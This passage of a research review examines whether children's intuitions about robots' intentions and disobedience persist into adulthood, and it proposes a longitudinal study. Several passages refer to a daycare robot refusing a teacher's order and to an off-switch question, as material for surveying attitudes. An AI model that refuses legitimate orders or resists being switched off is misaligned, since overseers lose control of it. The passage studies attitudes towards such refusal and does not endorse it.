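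Children's views may also be changing as robots become more common. *He Can Walk, He Just Doesn't Want To* (2024) draws on five years of research with Polish children, during which a cat-like robot called Kerfuś became well known in Poland. The children at first tended to see robots as either machine-like or human-like, but later saw them as mechanical things with some human features. Growing up could not explain a difference between the answers of seven-year-olds in 2018 and those of seven-year-olds in 2023. The title, apparently a child's remark about a robot, is an example of mistaking inability for refusal.

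Asking children and adults the same questions every few years would show whether adults' views are changing too. No such survey about disobedient machines appears to exist. The AIMS survey has included questions about subservient AI, but only for adults. Researchers could ask adults whether they had talking toys as children, but people who like machines may remember such toys better, which would make childhood exposure seem more important than it was.

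### Adults who have to answer quickly

Psychologists test whether adults keep a childhood intuition despite their later views by giving them too little time to think. They have most often tested explanations that refer to a purpose. Kelemen (1999) found that American schoolchildren were more likely than adults to say that natural things, including non-living ones, have their properties for a purpose. A child might say that rocks are pointy so that animals won't sit on them. The children still preferred such explanations after hearing about the physical process that forms things like rocks.

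Adults usually reject these purpose-based explanations, but they accept more of them when hurried. In Kelemen and Rosset's *The human function compunction* (2009), adults who had to answer quickly accepted more false statements about purpose, such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life", than adults with no time limit. They did not make more mistakes about other false statements, such as that hills form because floodwater freezes, so they were not just guessing or agreeing with everything.

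The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that physical scientists and humanities academics also accepted more purpose-based explanations under time pressure. Both groups accepted fewer than students did, but the scientists' training gave them no advantage over the humanities academics. Rottman and colleagues (2017) report that other researchers have repeated the effect with American and Irish adults, but that one unpublished attempt failed.

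These results fit the idea that a childhood intuition can persist after people learn reasons to reject it. But nobody questioned the same people as children. A physicist who says in a hurry that the sun shines to keep us warm may be relying on a belief from the age of six, or on a figure of speech learned later.

Zerka (2023) used a similar method with robots in *Intentionality Attribution to Social Robots*, a Warsaw dissertation that analysed the answers of 206 Polish adults. Each saw a picture of a man called Robert, a human-like robot or a mechanical robot, and then judged whether things the man or robot had done were intentional or accidental. Some had 2.4 seconds for each answer, and the others had no time limit. The table shows how often they said "intentional", averaged over the man and the two robots.

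| Kind of act | Example | No time limit | 2.4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly accidental | Fell down the stairs | 9% | 22% |
| Usually accidental | Broke the vase | 25% | 36% |
| Usually intentional | Deleted the email | 69% | 52% |
| Clearly intentional | Baked a cake | 86% | 68% |

All four figures moved towards 50 per cent when people were hurried, as they would if some people were guessing. The rises in the first two rows look like a childlike habit of seeing intentions everywhere, but the falls in the last two rows show the opposite. If four in ten of the hurried answers had been coin tosses, the last column would be about 25, 35, 61 and 71 per cent, which is close to the real figures in three of the four rows. Zerka checked that people were not guessing all the time, but they may still have guessed sometimes. Guessing fits less well with the drop for acts that are usually intentional,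 which was reliable only for the man.

The adults also called the robots' accidents intentional more often than Robert's, with or without the time limit. Zerka suggests that they did not expect machines to make mistakes, so they assumed that whatever a robot did was part of its design. If so, they were not returning to the idea that a robot has a will of its own. Some of the older children who said that Roomba acted "on purpose" may also have meant that its actions were part of its design.

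Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022), in *Cognitive load affects early processes involved in mentalizing robot behaviour*, tested adults under mental load rather than time pressure. The adults looked at pictures of the robot iCub and chose between two descriptions, one about its mind ("iCub understood that the girl wants the ball") and one about its mechanism ("iCub tracked the girl's hand movements"). In three of the four experiments, they also had to remember a pattern of black and white squares.

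When 72 adults were remembering a complicated pattern while they looked at the pictures, those who chose the description of iCub's mind did so about 0.4 seconds faster than those who chose the mechanical one. There was no reliable difference when the pattern was simple, or when people saw the pattern only after looking at the pictures. Spatola and colleagues conclude that describing a robot's mind takes less effort than describing its mechanism, and that this matters most while people are first working out what the robot is doing.

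The harder pattern did not change people's choices in two of the experiments, though, and in the third it shifted them towards the mind by only about five percentage points. This is weaker evidence of a buried intuition than the studies of purpose, in which hurried adults accepted statements they would otherwise reject. Other evidence is more favourable. Spatola and Chaminade (2022), in *Cognitive load increases anthropomorphism of humanoid robot*, found that adults saw a robot as more human-like when their minds were busy. Fiala, Arico and Nichols, in *You, Robot*, argue that people judge robots' minds as they judge other minds, by one quick route and one slower one.

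All of these experiments tested adults' views of what robots think or intend. No study appears to have made adults judge quickly whether a robot should have obeyed, or compared their answers with those of children who heard the same story. So an adult who approves of the daycare robot's refusal might still call the robot naughty if given only two seconds to answer.

### Differences between countries

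Research on how people explain nature by its purpose suggests that schooling, as well as maturing, affects whether childhood intuitions last, so these intuitions may not change in the same way everywhere. In *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, Casler and Kelemen (2008) studied Romani adults in Romania to find out whether age or learning science leads people to stop giving such explanations. Adults with more Western-style education were more selective about them. Religion may also play a part, since research in China by Rottman and colleagues suggests that people in a more secular culture may accept fewer of these explanations to begin with.

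The same could be true of robots. Flanagan and Kushnir suggest that older children see robots as less free because they have learned that programs limit what machines can do. If this is right, children who take programming lessons at seven should change their minds earlier than children who don't, and adults who never learn about programs might not do so at all. Children's beliefs about other invisible or unusual minds also depend on what adults teach them. For example, the age at which children think God can do impossible things varies with their religion.

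Adults in different countries seem to see machines differently. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) cites studies in which people from countries such as China and Japan were more likely to attribute a mind to machines than people from countries such as the United States, Germany and Italy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more complicated pattern, in which personal beliefs about whether objects have life or spirit affect how human-like a robot seems overall, while culture affects whether people credit it with thoughts or with emotions.

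These comparisons do not show when the differences begin. If six-year-olds in Japan and Germany agreed about a robot and 26-year-olds did not, people in at least one of the countries would probably have learned to judge it differently as they grew up. If the six-year-olds already differed as much as the adults, culture would have shaped their views by that age, and those views might well last. To test this, researchers would need to have children and adults in both countries judge the same robot. The fairness study with American and Israeli children comes close, but it included no adults, and only the Israeli children saw the robot move.

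### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would follow children from the age of five to 25, in at least two countries. A new group of five-year-olds would join every five years, so that researchers could compare people of the same age who were born at different times. Many would drop out. If 2,000 children started and 5 per cent of those remaining left each year, about 720 would still be taking part after 20 years. At each stage, the researchers would also test newcomers of the same age, in case the regular participants had remembered their earlier answers.

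The main test would be the four-version story of the teacher and the daycare robot, including the question about the off switch, and would add a question about whether the robot could have done otherwise. From about age 16, participants would also say when an AI system they use should refuse an order or accept correction. The researchers would need to show the original robot every time to keep the test the same, and also a current machine, since a robot from 2027 may look outdated in 2047.

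The youngest children need simpler measures. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019), in *Assessing Children's Perceptions and Acceptance of a Social Robot*, piloted a picture-sorting task and a questionnaire meant to track how children aged four to seven see a robot over time. Adults may say what they think sounds sensible, so it would be useful to check their answers against their behaviour. Law and colleagues designed a task that people can complete only by treating a robot as an object to be handled, which should be harder for anyone who instinctively treats it as a social partner.

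To look for childhood intuitions that adults suppress when they have time to think, the researchers would have the adults answer some questions without a time limit and similar ones within two or three seconds. They would include questions with obvious answers to detect guessing. The table shows the results predicted for each way the intuitions might persist.

| What happened to the childhood view | Unhurried answers at 25 | Hurried answers at 25 |
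|---|---|---|
| It persisted unchanged | Match the person's own answers at five | Match them too |
| The adult replaced it | Differ from the answers at five | Differ just as much |
| It survives beneath the adult view | Differ from the answers at five | Move back towards them |

A study has to compare each person's answers as a child with their own answers as an adult. If half the participants approve of the robot's refusal at five and half approve at 25, they may not be the same people. And if hurried adults all move towards the typical five-year-old's answer, regardless of what they said at that age, they may be using a shortcut that anyone would use under pressure.

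This would show whether the intuitions last, but not whether childhood experience with machines shaped them. To test that, the researchers would have to lend talking robots to randomly chosen families and not to others. They could also give some children a robot that always obeys and others one that sometimes refuses. If the two groups still expected different things of AI at 25, the most likely reason would be the difference between their robots.

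Researchers could learn something much sooner from the Dutch children who received a Cozmo in 2019 and are now about 15 or 16. If the parents agreed, researchers could repeat the original four statements and add questions about whether an AI may refuse an order and whether its owner may change it. They could then compare the children who said at eight that Cozmo does what it wants with those who said it does not.
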